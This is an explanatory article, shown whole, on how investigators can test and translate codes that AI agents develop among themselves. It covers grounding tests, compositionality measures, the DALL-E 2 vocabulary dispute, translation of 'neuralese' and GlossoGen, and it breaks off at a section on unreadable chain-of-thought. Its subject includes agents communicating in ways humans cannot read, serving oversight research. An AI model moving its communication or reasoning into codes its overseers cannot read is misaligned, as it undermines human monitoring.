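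An investigator can use this approach with any agents that can be rerun. If swapping messages has no effect during the agents' normal work, the investigator can give the sender a fact that the receiver needs and cannot get elsewhere. If the receiver then acts on the fact, the channel can carry information, and the earlier result shows only that the receiver didn't depend on the messages for its normal tasks. If the receiver fails but succeeds when the same fact appears in its instructions, either the sender did not transmit the fact or the receiver could not extract it from the message.

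## Testing what the messages refer to

If swapping messages changes what a receiver does, their content matters, but the investigator still doesn't know what that content is. When two agents keep picking out the right photograph of a dog, their success shows only that the messages separate that photograph from the other candidates, not that the agents have a word for "dog". If every dog in the photographs stands on grass, a symbol for "grass" or "green" would earn the same rewards.

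The messages may not describe anything a person would notice. *The emergence of visual semantics through communication games* (2021) points out that agents could succeed by hashing, which means calculating a short code from a picture's raw pixels. A hash can identify a picture without describing it, as a serial number identifies a car. Choosing between two images takes 1 bit. In the paper's game, the receiver has to find the target among 128 images, so the message may need to carry as much as 7 bits, but a hash could still supply them.

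Readers can misunderstand messages even when the words are familiar. Lazaridou and Baroni describe an experiment that kept agents' messages fluent and grammatical but didn't tie the words to their English meanings, so "dogs" could have referred to cats. In another experiment, agents took "Mike has a hat" to mean that Mike has a yellow hat, even where the context gave no reason to think so.

### The visual-noise experiment

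The clearest demonstration comes from the referential game with two photographs, which agents could also play when random noise replaced the pictures. In *How agents see things*, Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018) trained agents on two versions of the game, using photographs of 463 kinds of object and an alphabet of 100 symbols. In one version, the sender and receiver saw the same two photographs. In the other, they saw different photographs of the same two kinds of object, so if the sender saw one beaver, the receiver saw another. Earlier researchers had designed this second version to encourage words for kinds of object, because the agents could not rely on details of a particular picture.

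Bouchacourt and Baroni then tested both groups of agents on new photographs and on pairs of random noise patterns. The table shows how often the receiver chose correctly. Guessing would give 50%.

| Training | Same photographs | Different photographs | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same photographs | 100% | 72% | 95% |
| Different photographs | 98% | 83% | 87% |

The agents could still have named the objects in photographs and used some other method only for noise. To see how the agents treated the photographs, the researchers examined the vectors that each agent computed from them. For each agent, they measured how similar the vectors were for every pair of photographs. They then calculated how closely these similarities matched between the two agents.

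In successful runs of the same-photograph game, the correlation between the agents was 0.98, but each agent's correlation with its input was only 0.33. The input came from an image-recognition network, which tends to give similar vectors to objects of the same kind. Two photographs of avocados had a similarity of 0.82 in the input but −0.27 in the sender, while the similarity between a cabin in a field and a telephone rose from 0.02 to 0.94. The agents had developed a shared way of grouping pictures that people would not recognize.

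Bouchacourt and Baroni conjectured that the agents compared low-level properties of the two pictures, but did not identify which ones. Facebook's summary of the work, *Toward a deeper understanding of the way AI agents see things*, presents the conjecture as a finding. The 72% score on different photographs shows that the agents' symbols reflected something that pictures of the same kind share, but this could be a shallow property such as color, since most beavers are brown.

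In another, less informative test, the researchers swapped which of two noise patterns was the target, and the sender's preferred symbol changed for more than 99% of 1,000 pairs. They took this as a sign that the sender compares the two patterns. But a sender that described only the target would also change its symbol when the target changed. A better test would keep the target and replace only the other pattern. The symbol should then stay the same if it describes only the target, but sometimes change if it expresses a comparison such as "the brighter one".

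### Making rival interpretations disagree

The same reasoning gives a general way to test what a message refers to, known as a grounding test. It requires access to the sender and control over its input.

1. List the possible meanings of the message, including dull ones such as a background color or the position of an object.
2. Turn each meaning into a rule for when the sender should use the message.
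3. Build inputs on which the rules disagree, and write down what each rule predicts.
4. Run the sender on many examples of each input and see which rule its messages follow.
5. Give the receiver the same message with candidates that separate the meanings, and see which one it picks.

Suppose a sender has used A for dogs and B for cars, but in the log the dogs are always on grass and darker than the cars beside them. A could then mean "dog", "on grass" or "darker", and three pairs of pictures are enough to distinguish these explanations.

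| Target | Other picture | If A means "dog" | If A means "grass" | If A means "the darker picture" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark dog indoors | Light car on grass | A | B | A |
| Light dog on grass | Dark car on a road | A | A | B |
| Dark car on grass | Light dog indoors | B | A | A |

If the sender outputs B, A, B, all three explanations are wrong, though "dog on grass" would fit. If it outputs A, A, B, "dog" remains possible, but so do "animal" and "furry thing". The next round of pictures should therefore include cats and fur coats. The test can only eliminate meanings that someone has thought of. An investigator who cannot rerun the sender can search the log for cases where the explanations predict different messages, such as a dog photographed indoors.

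Noise is a useful extra input because it contains nothing a person could name. If the agents still succeed at the task, they don't need the supposed meaning. Failure shows little, since neural networks often fail on unfamiliar input whatever their messages mean.

### Testing new combinations

Another test uses familiar properties in new combinations. For example, agents that have learned to communicate about blue squares and red circles might be tested on blue circles. They should succeed if their code is compositional, which means that the meaning of a message depends on the meanings of its parts and how they are combined.

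*Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog* (Kottur, Moura and colleagues, 2017) uses a game to study what agents' messages refer to. One agent, the answerer, saw an object with one of four colors, one of four shapes and one of four line styles. The other, the questioner, could not see the object but had to report two of its properties, such as color and shape. In each of two rounds, both agents sent one symbol, and after the second round the questioner guessed. The researchers trained the agents on 80% of the 64 possible objects and kept the rest for testing.

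In three versions of the game, the agents solved every task on the training objects, but they did so with very different codes.

- With 64 symbols each, the answerer mostly ignored the questions and used pairs of symbols as serial numbers for whole objects. Both "14, 31" and "40, 1" meant a filled red triangle. On new objects, the questioner got both properties right only 25.6% of the time. Random guessing would give about 6%.
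- With 3 symbols for questions and 12 for answers, the agents could have had one symbol for each property. But the answerer's second symbol had no meaning without its first, and the same symbol described different properties in different tasks. This code coped better with new objects but still failed on unfamiliar combinations.
- With 3 symbols for questions and 4 for answers, and with the answerer's memory erased between rounds, each question symbol came to stand for one property. In reply to the color question, 1 always meant blue. The score on new objects rose to 74.4%.

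All these codes scored perfectly on the training objects, so an investigator could not have told them apart by those scores alone. A dictionary of single symbols would have worked only for the last code, and each answer symbol would still have needed a separate entry for each question.

### Topographic similarity

Researchers often measure how regular a code is by its topographic similarity, the correlation between differences in meaning and differences in form. For every pair of objects, they measure the difference in meaning by counting the properties that differ, and the difference in form by counting the edits that would turn one object's message into the other's. The score runs from −1 to 1, and a high score means that similar objects have similar messages.

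The following two codes describe red or blue circles and squares.

| Object | Regular code | Scrambled code |
|---|---|---|
| Red circle | AX | AX |
| Red square | AY | BY |
| Blue circle | BX | AY |
| Blue square | BY | BX |

Four objects form six pairs.

| Pair | Properties that differ | Letters that differ, regular code | Letters that differ, scrambled code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red circle, red square | 1 | 1 | 2 |
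| Red circle, blue circle | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Red circle, blue square | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Red square, blue circle | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Red square, blue square | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Blue circle, blue square | 1 | 1 | 2 |

For the regular code, the letters match the properties in every row, so the score is 1. For the scrambled code, each column averages 4/3. Multiplying each row's two deviations from this average and adding up the results gives −2/3. The squared deviations in each column add up to 4/3, so the correlation is (−2/3) / (4/3), or −0.5. Researchers usually correlate ranks instead of the numbers themselves, but here the result is the same.

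Both codes identify every object exactly. If the four objects are equally common, each code carries 2 bits per message, the maximum for four objects. A low score is therefore evidence of irregular coding, not of a lack of information. Even the scrambled code is partly regular, since A always means circle and B always means square. Only the meaning of the second letter depends on the first, with X meaning red after A and blue after B.

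With only four objects, a high score is weak evidence that the code is regular. Of the 24 ways to assign these four messages to the objects, 8 score 1 and 16 score −0.5, so a code chosen at random would look perfectly regular a third of the time. The investigator can check for this with a permutation test.

The score also depends on which properties the investigator includes. If the messages describe brightness, a comparison based on color and shape could give a low score even if the code is perfectly regular.

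### Codes that generalize without being regular

Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2020) found in *Compositionality and Generalization in Emergent Languages* that agents can handle new combinations without a compositional code, contrary to what the game that Kottur and colleagues devised might suggest. A sender had to describe an item with two to four properties, each with 4 to 100 possible values, and a receiver had to reconstruct it. They held back 10% of the combinations for testing.

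When there were enough possible items, agents handled new combinations almost perfectly. But their accuracy on new combinations was significantly correlated with at least one of three measures of compositionality in only 4 of the 141 settings tested. In one setting examined closely, codes that were more than 98% accurate on new combinations had topographic similarities from 0.11 to 0.64.

Positional disentanglement, another of the measures, tests whether each position in a message carries information about a single property. For each position, the investigator finds the two properties that have the most mutual information with the symbol there, subtracts the smaller value from the larger, and divides by the symbol's entropy. The score is the average over all positions. The scrambled code for circles and squares scores 0.5, because its first letter scores 1 and its second 0. In the experiment,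 90% of the codes that scored above 0.5 on this measure were more than 80% accurate on new combinations, compared with 11% of those that scored above 0.5 on topographic similarity. A high score is therefore a good sign that a code will extend to new cases, though a low score doesn't rule this out.

Chaabouni and colleagues also showed how to find out what each part of a message contributes. They took a code that used three-symbol messages to describe two properties, each with 100 possible values. They shuffled the symbols at some positions across messages and recorded how often the trained receiver still got each property right.

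| Positions left in place | Property 1 correct | Property 2 correct |
|---|---|---|
| First only | 1% | 3% |
| Second only | 1% | 68% |
| Third only | 89% | 1% |
| Second and third | 89% | 69% |
| First and third | 100% | 3% |
| First and second | 1% | 100% |

The third symbol mostly conveys property 1 and the second mostly conveys property 2. The first symbol resolves cases that the other two leave ambiguous, so an investigator who tested only one symbol at a time might have dismissed it as noise.

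Regular codes seem easier to learn. When the researchers froze a sender and trained a new receiver to understand it, learning speed correlated with the measures of compositionality at up to 0.87, but at only about 0.34 for receivers with a different kind of network. *Emergent Language Generalization and Acquisition Speed are not tied to Compositionality* (2020), by Kharitonov and Baroni, disputes this link.

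In the later paper *Interpretable agent communication from scratch*, Dessì, Kharitonov and Baroni trained networks that could communicate about kinds of object they had not seen in training, using a code that people could partly interpret. Their success with new kinds of object isn't in itself evidence that the networks had words for them, because the agents in the noise experiment also succeeded on unfamiliar input.

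In *Searching for Structure*, Kouwenhoven, Peeperkorn and Verhoef (2024) taught language models random made-up words for 15 objects that varied in shape, color and number. The vocabularies became more regular as pairs of models used them in a referential game, and a shuffling test showed that this was unlikely to be due to chance. Models with more regular vocabularies also labeled 12 new objects more systematically. These findings don't contradict the earlier results, because the researchers measured whether similar objects got similar labels, not whether another model could understand the labels. Passing a vocabulary from one model to the next made it easier to learn, but could also leave it with too few distinct words.

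A code may also be easier to learn when more agents share it. In *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication*, Toquebiau, Botoko Ekila and colleagues (2026) trained populations of agents to refer to colors and photographs with single symbols. They measured how often two agents used the same symbol for the same scene and found that languages with more agreement were easier to learn. But agreement does not show what a symbol means, as in the earlier example of two agents with a correlation of 0.98.

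### The DALL-E 2 vocabulary dispute

DALL-E 2, which OpenAI released in 2022, drew pictures from written descriptions and often filled them with gibberish text. *Discovering the Hidden Vocabulary of DALLE-2* (Daras and Dimakis, 2022) claimed that some of this text had meaning. The researchers asked for a picture of two farmers talking about vegetables, with subtitles, then used the gibberish from the picture as new descriptions. "Vicootes" produced vegetables and "Apoploe vesrreaitais" produced birds. A longer phrase, beginning "Contarra", seemed to mean bugs. When the researchers joined the last two phrases with "eating", some of the pictures showed birds eating bugs.

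DALL-E 2 was both sender and receiver here, so the claim is both that a phrase had a stable effect on what the system drew and that the system wrote the phrase because of the phrase's meaning.

The evidence for a stable effect varied by phrase. Daras and Dimakis reported that the "Contarra" phrase produced bugs in only about half of the images. According to Vice's *Image-Generating AI Keeps Doing Weird Stuff We Don't Understand*, the researcher Benjamin Hilton added "3D render" to a bug phrase and got sea creatures and rocks. The bird phrase was more reliable. Felton (2022), in *Text To Image AI Has Created Its Own Secret Language, Researcher Claims*, quotes Hilton conceding that it returned birds every time. But when Daras and Dimakis tried it in several artistic styles, it sometimes produced flying insects, and they described what the images had in common as "something that flies". Anyone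 who broadens a meaning to fit the results should test the broader meaning on new images.

Even a consistent effect may not be unusual. In *Reading tea leaves*, on AI Weirdness, Janelle Shane typed in "wltlttf", a garbled name from an old paint-color generator, and got a clear, identifiable set of images. An article in The Conversation explained that DALL-E 2 could not reply that it didn't understand, so it always drew something. The effects of real words also varied. Rassin, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2022) found in *DALLE-2 is Seeing Double* that the system could draw both senses of an ambiguous noun at once, or apply one word to two different objects. A phrase whose effect changes with context might therefore be behaving like an ordinary word.

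A fair test would put the phrase into perhaps 20 contexts chosen in advance, such as a photograph, a 3D render and a scene with another animal. The investigator would generate the same number of images for each context, keep them all, and ask people who haven't seen the descriptions to say what the images show. For comparison, the investigator would repeat the test with other text in the same contexts.

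| Text put in place of the phrase | What the comparison tests |
|---|---|
| "Bird" | Whether the phrase is as reliable as a real word |
| Random strings of the same length | Whether any gibberish would produce a consistent subject |
| Invented names that look like Latin | Whether a resemblance to scientific names explains the effect |

The last comparison matters because "Apoploe" resembles Apodidae, the scientific name for a family of birds, as The Conversation noted. DALL-E 2 processed text in fragments, so part of an unfamiliar word could have led it to produce images of birds. Daras and Dimakis suspected that the system gave the phrase a vector close to that of "bird". Either explanation would account for a real effect without the system having a private vocabulary.

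There was less evidence that the system wrote phrases for their meaning. The bird phrase came from a picture of farmers talking about vegetables, and Daras and Dimakis suggested that the farmers might have been discussing birds that interfered with their crops. If the phrase had produced insects or rain, a similar story could have explained those too. They also asked for a picture of two whales talking about food, and the gibberish in it produced seafood when used as a prompt. Hilton repeated the request until the text was legible and got "Evve waeles", which may just be a misspelling of "whales".

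Shane's informal trials also gave mixed results. Gibberish from a picture of cereal shapes tended to produce pictures of food, but a string that labeled a snail in a chart of mammals produced pictures of grand architecture. Shane guessed that the gibberish was not random, partly because some strings were garbled versions of words in the request.

An investigator could test this part of the claim by requesting captioned pictures on ten topics, collecting 20 gibberish strings from each topic, and using each of the 200 strings as a new description. People who don't know where each string came from would guess its topic from the images it produced. They would get about 20 right by chance if the topics were equally easy to guess, and shuffling the topic labels would show how much that number varies by chance. Strings that resemble words in the original request should be scored separately, since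 they could succeed as misspellings. The investigator should also count every string tried, because Daras and Dimakis said that reliable phrases were hard to find, and a long enough search will turn up a few by luck.

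## Translating the messages and checking the translation

A grounding test checks one proposed meaning at a time. To follow a whole conversation, an investigator needs a rule for translating any message into ordinary language. The investigator can build this rule by matching messages to the situations in which they occur, by matching them to phrases that would give a listener the same beliefs, or by training a translation program on a large collection of messages without examples of correct translations.

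### Matching messages to situations

The simplest method is to gather all the situations in which the sender used a message and look for what they share. Levy, Paradise and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Translation of Emergent Communication*, did this with agents playing a referential game with photographs. The researchers selected photographs that showed only one kind of object and labeled each message with the category it accompanied most often. They then used these labels to guess the category from the message alone. With 12 categories, the guesses had an F1 score of 0.64. A perfect F1 score is 1, and both wrong guesses and missed cases lower it.

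For 67% of the messages, one category accounted for more than half of the photographs, and for 23% it accounted for more than 90%. An investigator should compare such figures with the same figures calculated from shuffled data, because a message that the sender used only once has only one photograph, so one category always accounts for 100%.

If people have described the same situations, for example in captions, the investigator can translate each message as the phrase people use most often in the situations where it is sent. But people and machines may convey different information in the same situation. Suppose an agent could be at any of four gates and sends Z only from the north gate. People at the north gate say "I'm here" 70% of the time and "north gate" 30% of the time, and they say "I'm here" just as often at the other gates. This method would translate Z as "I'm here", which doesn't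 indicate that the agent is at the north gate.

### Matching beliefs

Andreas, Dragan and Klein (2017), in *Translating Neuralese*, avoided this problem by comparing what a listener would believe after each message. "Neuralese" is their name for the vectors that neural networks exchange. They count a phrase h as a good translation of a message z if both lead a listener to similar beliefs about the sender's state, x. The mismatch is

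Σ p(x|z) log₂ [p(x|z) / p(x|h)]

where the sum runs over the possible states. It is zero when the beliefs are identical.

| Phrase | How often people say it at the north gate | Listener's probability that the speaker is there | Mismatch with Z (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm here" | 70% | 25% | 2 |
| "North gate" | 30% | 100% | 0 |

Andreas and colleagues average the mismatch over the situations a listener might be in, because a phrase such as "the other one" means different things in different situations. Computing this average requires the probability that the sender would produce each message in each state, which usually means running the sender many times. The probabilities for the phrases come from transcripts of people doing the same task.

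A translation that preserves beliefs may lead to the wrong action. Andreas and colleagues imagine one language with a name for each of three shapes and another with two words, "few" and "many", for the number of sides. A listener has to pull a lever marked "large" or "small" to match the shape's size. "Many" is the more accurate translation of "hexagon", but only "few" guarantees that the listener pulls the correct lever. Andreas and colleagues chose to preserve beliefs because they wanted people to understand what the agents were communicating, and "few" would mislead a reader about what the sender saw.

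They also proved that this choice leads to a limited loss of reward in simple games. If rewards run from 0 to 1 and the mismatch is at most D nats, a listener that always picks the best action given its beliefs loses at most √(2D) on average. A mismatch of 0.005 nats therefore reduces the average reward by at most 0.1. Above 0.5 nats the limit is no longer useful, because it exceeds 1, the largest possible loss. In experiments with a driving game and two referential games, the method beat a more conventional translation rule at predicting the sender's state and at helping agents cooperate with speakers of the other language.

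The method can only translate a message into a phrase that people used. If two agents compare the brightness of patches in a picture but no person mentioned brightness, even the best available phrase will be wrong. A large mismatch suggests this problem, so the investigator should report the size of the mismatch with each translation.

### Translation without paired examples

Levy and colleagues also translated messages without showing their program any messages paired with English equivalents. Their agents used MSCOCO, which has about 118,000 training photographs with five captions each. The sender saw one photograph and sent six symbols from an alphabet of 64, and the receiver had to find that photograph among ten.

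The researchers ran four versions of the game, which differed in the nine wrong photographs. If the target was a giraffe, the wrong photographs all showed giraffes in the category game and related things, such as cows, in the supercategory game. In the inter-category game, each came from a different category, and in the fourth version they were random.

The translation program learned in four steps.

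1. The researchers started with a language model already trained on a large amount of English.
2. They continued its training on the agents' messages, so that it represented both languages with the same kind of vectors.
3. They dropped, blanked out or reordered parts of messages and captions, and trained the model to restore the originals.
4. They had the model translate captions into the agents' code and back again, and did the same for messages in the other direction, training it to recover what it started with.

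This can work when both collections describe similar things in similar proportions, because the program can then line up their patterns. The table shows the results. BLEU measures, on a scale of 0 to 100, how many word sequences a translation shares with a correct version. Each photograph had five captions, and the researchers counted the best match. CLIP scores measure how well a sentence fits a picture.

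| Source of the messages | Receiver's accuracy (10 candidates) | BLEU | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inter-category game | 78.4% | 9.21 | 0.191 |
| Category game | 70.5% | 7.41 | 0.180 |
| Random game | 80.2% | 6.85 | 0.183 |
| Supercategory game | 77.4% | 6.08 | 0.176 |
| Untrained agents | 13.6% | 0.07 | 0.151 |
| Chinese captions | – | 5.65 | – |

A low BLEU score is weak evidence that a code lacks meaning. Chinese certainly has meaning, yet the same program scored lower on it than on all four games, even after learning from 30,000 captions. It translated a caption about two zebras as "a herd of elephants".

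The translations of the agents' messages often had the right theme and the wrong details. A woman with a tennis racket became a man, a black shirt became blue, and a laptop beside a monitor became "a laptop and a mouse". These examples come from the 1,000 translations with the highest BLEU scores, so typical ones were probably worse. Real captions had an average CLIP score of 0.29, and even the best game's translations closed less than a third of the gap between the score for untrained agents and the score for real captions.

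The entropy of the messages helps explain the invented details. It averaged between 6.8 and 9.3 bits, depending on the game, which is equivalent to 110 to 620 equally common messages. A ten-word caption can specify far more than that, so the program must have filled in many details that are common in captions.

Untrained agents are also a weak control. Their messages were so varied and arbitrary that the program had little to learn from and translated them into poor English. A better control would keep the trained agents' translations but score each one against the captions of a different photograph. This would show how much of the BLEU score comes from phrases that many captions share, such as "a man standing on".

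The program also had a large advantage because its English text described the same kinds of photographs that the agents saw. An investigator who doesn't know what the messages are about has to guess which English text to use. If Levy and colleagues had used weather reports, the program would probably have translated the same messages as forecasts.

#### What makes a code translatable

Levy and colleagues found that the supercategory game produced the most varied messages and the lowest BLEU score. In the category game, where all the candidates showed the same kind of object, agents used only 56% of the available symbols, and their simpler code was easier to translate. The researchers suggest that these agents relied on features such as camera angle and background. The results did not fit their expectation that harder games would produce more detailed messages that would be easier to translate.

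The researchers think the inter-category game did best because its candidates came from different categories, which encouraged messages about kinds of object. Codes were easier to translate when whole messages closely matched such concepts, and harder when each position in a message stood for a single property, even though Chaabouni and colleagues had found that codes of the second kind usually extend to new combinations. These comparisons rest on only three codes per game. Codes from different training runs also succeeded on different photographs, so a translation program for one pair of agents may not work for another.

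### How much text a decipherment needs

When an investigator has only text, several translations may fit it equally well. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, worked out how much text a codebreaker needs before only one solution is likely to fit. This amount is the unicity distance:

unicity distance = bits in the key / bits of redundancy per letter

The key is the secret that links the code to the original text. A simple substitution cipher, which replaces each letter of the alphabet with another, has 26! possible keys (26 × 25 × 24 and so on), or about 88.4 bits. A letter chosen at random from 26 carries 4.7 bits, the most a letter could carry, but a letter of English text carries about 1.5 on average. The difference, 3.2 bits, is the redundancy. Pommerening, in *Theoretical Security*, divides 88.4 by 3.2 to get 27.6, so the codebreaker needs about 28 letters to identify the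 key.

The formula works because each extra letter makes a wrong key less likely to produce English by chance. For a text of n letters, the estimated number of wrong keys that produce something like English is 2^(88.4 − 3.2n). That is about 22 million keys for 20 letters, though many of these differ only in letters that the text doesn't contain. The estimate falls below one for 28 letters and to about one in 800 billion for 40.

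The answer is approximate even for English. The University of Miami's *Unicity Distance* gives 25 letters for the same cipher, which implies about 3.5 bits of redundancy per letter. *Revisiting the Unicity Distance through a Channel Transmission Perspective* (2024) reports that the classical estimate for simple substitution is off by about ten letters. For a cipher that shifts every letter by the same number of places, the formula gives only 1.5 letters, but Pommerening's worked example suggested about five.

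#### Why the estimate fails for an unknown language

For machine messages, the investigator usually knows neither number in the formula. The figure of 3.2 bits comes from long study of English. Agents may use a code with almost no redundancy, such as a serial number for each object, and dividing by a number close to zero makes the unicity distance enormous. Text alone would then not be enough to identify a single reading.

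The key may also be much larger. If agents replace each of 1,000 words with an arbitrary code word, there are 1,000! possible dictionaries, which makes the key about 8,530 bits. Even with 4 bits of redundancy per word, the investigator would need more than 2,000 words of messages to identify the right one.

Searching through many possible languages gives a solver little extra freedom. Choosing among 400 languages adds fewer than 9 bits to the key, equivalent to about three letters of English. Freedom to choose a new reading for every symbol is far more damaging, because it grows with the length of the text. A solver who can pick from ten meanings each time a letter appears gains 3.3 bits of freedom per letter. This is more than the redundancy of English, so the solver can expect to find English in a text of any length, including random text.

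The formula also assumes that a correct solution exists. It estimates when only one reading will fit a genuine cipher, so it can't show that the text is a cipher.

A log of what the sender saw can make up for missing redundancy, so a code that is impossible to break from the text alone may be easy to break with a good log. If a message always identifies which of ten equally likely states the sender was in, each logged example supplies up to 3.3 bits of evidence about the dictionary.

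### Solutions that fit anything

A failed solution to the Voynich manuscript shows how too much freedom in translating can mislead capable people. In 1921 William Newbold, a philosopher at the University of Pennsylvania, claimed that the 13th-century friar Roger Bacon had hidden a message in tiny strokes within the manuscript's characters. Newbold converted the strokes to letters and rearranged the letters into Latin. Ten years later, the scholar John Manly showed that the strokes were cracks in the ink and that rearranging the letters could have produced many other texts.

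Computer methods can also produce doubtful translations. In 2016 Bradley Hauer and Grzegorz Kondrak, computer scientists at the University of Alberta, compared the Voynich manuscript with samples of 380 languages, allowing for words with missing vowels and rearranged letters. Hebrew was the closest match, and a Hebrew dictionary contained more than 80% of the words in their decipherment. After they corrected some spellings, Google Translate translated the opening as "She made recommendations to the priest, man of the house and me and people". Scholars have not accepted this as a solution.

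Five letters can be arranged in up to 120 ways, so ignoring letter order gives a solver up to 6.9 bits of freedom for each five-letter word. Leaving out vowels removes redundancy that might have exposed a wrong answer. The spelling corrections and the translation software added more freedom. To interpret the 80% figure, we would need to know how many dictionary words the same procedure finds in shuffled Voynich text.

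The glosses of Emergence World's "clean null" and "cold read" are more credible than these solutions because the agents used the terms hundreds of times in mostly readable English. When a sentence occurs only once, there are no other uses to check its gloss against.

### GlossoGen

*GlossoGen* (Stengel-Eskin, Sander and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at the University of Texas at Austin and the University of Edinburgh, examines how such codes arise under controlled conditions. Language-model agents treat an alien patient called a Veyru, which Schmidt Sciences, the study's funder, describes as a cube-shaped being that gives off sounds and colors. One agent plays a stranger who is with the patient but knows nothing about its anatomy, and the other plays a doctor who knows the medicine but can't see the patient. The stranger has to report the symptoms and carry out the doctor's instructions,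 and the Veyru gets worse if they take too long.

The agents began in plain English and developed new vocabularies and grammars over repeated rounds. Nobody had told them to use a code, and they had no reason to hide anything. One instruction shrank from 151 characters to five, "@D8fB". According to *AI agents can develop languages humans can't understand* (2026), the other agent understood this string and acted on it.

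The five characters can't contain everything that was in the sentence. At about 1.5 bits per letter, 151 characters of English carry roughly 230 bits, while five keyboard characters can carry at most about 33. But the stranger already knows that the doctor is giving a treatment instruction, so the message only has to identify which one. An outsider who sees only the string lacks that context and has little evidence of what it means.

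Stengel-Eskin and colleagues found that agents developed new codes only when they were under pressure to be efficient, ran on a strong model, and could agree on conventions in a "postmortem" between rounds. An investigator should therefore check the log for such discussions. If they are in plain English, they may contain a dictionary for the code, which the investigator can test on later messages.

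The people who design a system can also make it efficient. In *When LLMs Develop Languages*, researchers asked models to invent compact notations for solving problems and kept those that gave correct answers with less text. With these notations, the models used three to six times fewer tokens than with ordinary written reasoning and had similar accuracy.

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues report that the agents' codes were compositional and that agents could form new words from existing parts. A compositional code can be translated with a smaller dictionary. If an instruction names one of ten treatments, one of ten body parts and one of ten doses, a code with a separate symbol for each treatment, body part and dose would need 30 entries, while a code with an unrelated string for each instruction would need 1,000. To test whether "@D8fB" belongs to a compositional code, an investigator could change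 one fact about the patient, rerun the doctor, and check whether only one part of the string changes. The investigator should repeat this for other facts and instructions.

### What a newcomer can show

The researchers also added new agents to groups that already had a code. The newcomers learned it by seeing it used, without a dictionary. Weaker models that could not have invented such a code could still learn one, so a group that includes weak models may still have a private code.

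A newcomer's success is evidence that the messages carry information. Two agents that have worked together for a long time may succeed through habit, shared memory or some clue outside the messages, but a newcomer has none of their history. If it studies past messages and then responds correctly to new ones in new cases, the messages must have a stable link to something the task requires, one regular enough to learn from examples.

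The test requires transcripts and the ability to run a new agent. The investigator gives the new agent some of the transcripts, pairs it with an original sender, and measures how often it acts correctly on cases it has not seen. The comparison groups are as important as the new agent.

| What the newcomer studies | What its score reveals |
|---|---|
| Original transcripts | How much it can learn from the code in use |
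| Transcripts with messages swapped between cases | How well it does by learning the task and ignoring the code |
| Original transcripts, but tested on new combinations of familiar facts | Whether it has learned rules or memorized whole messages |

If the first group does no better than the second, the newcomer's success is not evidence that it learned a code.

The original sender should stay fixed. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues found that newcomers took an active part in learning, so an adaptable sender might switch to plainer messages or agree on a new code with the newcomer. Pairing newcomers with one another causes a similar problem. University of Gothenburg's *AI learns languages in a similar way to humans* describes an experiment in which agents learned names for colors from an earlier generation's dialogues and then played with each other. This works well for studying how languages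 develop, but the new agents could have succeeded with names of their own.

A newcomer that fails may have seen too few examples or be too weak a learner. The investigator can check for this with a planted code, as with a classifier. If the newcomer succeeds, the code is learnable, but a person still won't know what the messages mean. The investigator could ask the newcomer to translate, but would then need to check its translations like any others.

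### Checking a proposed translation

Before checking a translation, the investigator should write down its rules and stop changing them. Each of the following checks can catch errors that the others miss.

#### Unseen messages

The translator works out the rules from some conversations and applies them to others it has never seen. The investigator compares these translations with the sender's recorded state. It is important to count new messages separately from repeated ones. In the four games that Levy and colleagues studied, on average only 0.8% to 6.9% of test messages had not occurred in training, so a translator could have done well by memorizing a few hundred stock phrases.

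#### The receiver's next action

The translator reads a message and predicts what the receiver did before checking the answer. This test requires only a log of past exchanges. A second person makes the same predictions from the context without the message. Suppose the receiver chose among four treatments for each of 100 patients. If the person without the message is right 45 times and the translator is right 75 times, the translation added useful information. The translator's score alone would show little, because some treatments may be obvious from the patient's history.

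A translation can predict actions and still be wrong. "Turn left" and "there is an obstacle on the right" lead to the same action on most roads. To tell them apart, the investigator needs cases where the left is blocked too.

#### Independent translators

Two people or teams translate the same messages without contact. A third person gets both sets in random order and tries to pair up the two translations of each message. With 20 messages, random matching would get one pair right on average, and five or more right only about once in 270 attempts.

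When different readers agree on a translation, something in the material led them to it, but that could be the context or an English word in the message. Two copies of the same language model are not independent readers, because they are likely to make the same guesses.

#### Forced choice

*Lost in Machine Translation* (2019) treats a good translation as one that lets a listener pick out the original sentence from a set of alternatives. The same idea works for machine messages. A reader who has not seen the message gets its translation and four recorded situations, and picks the one the sender was in. Guessing would be right 25% of the time.

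What the check can reveal depends on the alternatives the reader has to choose from. Given the translation "A man on a court with a tennis racket", a reader could easily pick out a tennis photograph from pictures of kitchens and giraffes, even if the player was a woman. If all four photographs showed tennis players, the reader might pick the wrong one. The investigator should therefore start with very different situations and move on to similar ones, to find out how much detail the translation gets right.

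If the receiver is available, it can make the choice instead. Levy and colleagues suggest translating a message into English and back into the agents' code, then testing whether the receiver still understands it. The two translators should learn the code separately, because otherwise a pair that swaps "dog" and "cat" in both directions would still pass.

#### Meaningless text

Language models can write a fluent translation of almost anything, so fluency is not evidence that a translation is right. To measure this tendency, the investigator mixes real messages with fakes made by shuffling the symbols in real messages. The investigator doesn't tell the model which are which and allows it to answer "unreadable" for any of them. If the model translates the fakes with as much detail and confidence as the real messages, its confidence can't be used to judge whether a translation is right.

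The translations of real messages may still be correct, so the investigator also needs to run the forced-choice check on translations of both real and fake messages, pairing each fake with the situation recorded for the message it replaced. If readers identify the right situation 60% of the time from real messages and 25% from fakes, the translator is getting information from the real ones. If they score 60% on both, it is probably relying on the surrounding conversation. The investigator can confirm this by having it infer the message's meaning from the conversation alone.

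In a compositional code, randomly reordering a message will sometimes produce another valid message, which the translator can read correctly. Swapping whole real messages between situations avoids this problem. The investigator then checks whether each translation fits the situation its message came from better than the one it was moved to.

A translation method can do well on average and still fail on rare but important messages, so the investigator should report results for each type of message and leave a message untranslated when there are too few examples to test its translation.

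## Testing whether unreadable reasoning helps the model that writes it

A model that writes a chain of thought is also the receiver of that text, because each new token can depend on everything already written. An investigator can therefore change the unreadable passages, rerun the model from that point and see whether its answers get worse, much as in replays of messages between agents.

Worse answers without the passages don't prove that the passages contained information. Text can help a model answer correctly more often without storing anything the model can use later, such as a partial result.

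| Text in the chain of thought | Informs the model? | Helps it? |
|---|---|---|
| A partial result that the model needs later | Yes | Yes |
| A second copy of an answer the model would have given anyway | Yes | No |
| A row of dots, if the model keeps computing while it writes them | No | Yes |
| Random words from a faulty server | No | No |

### DeepSeek R1 and the 53% drop

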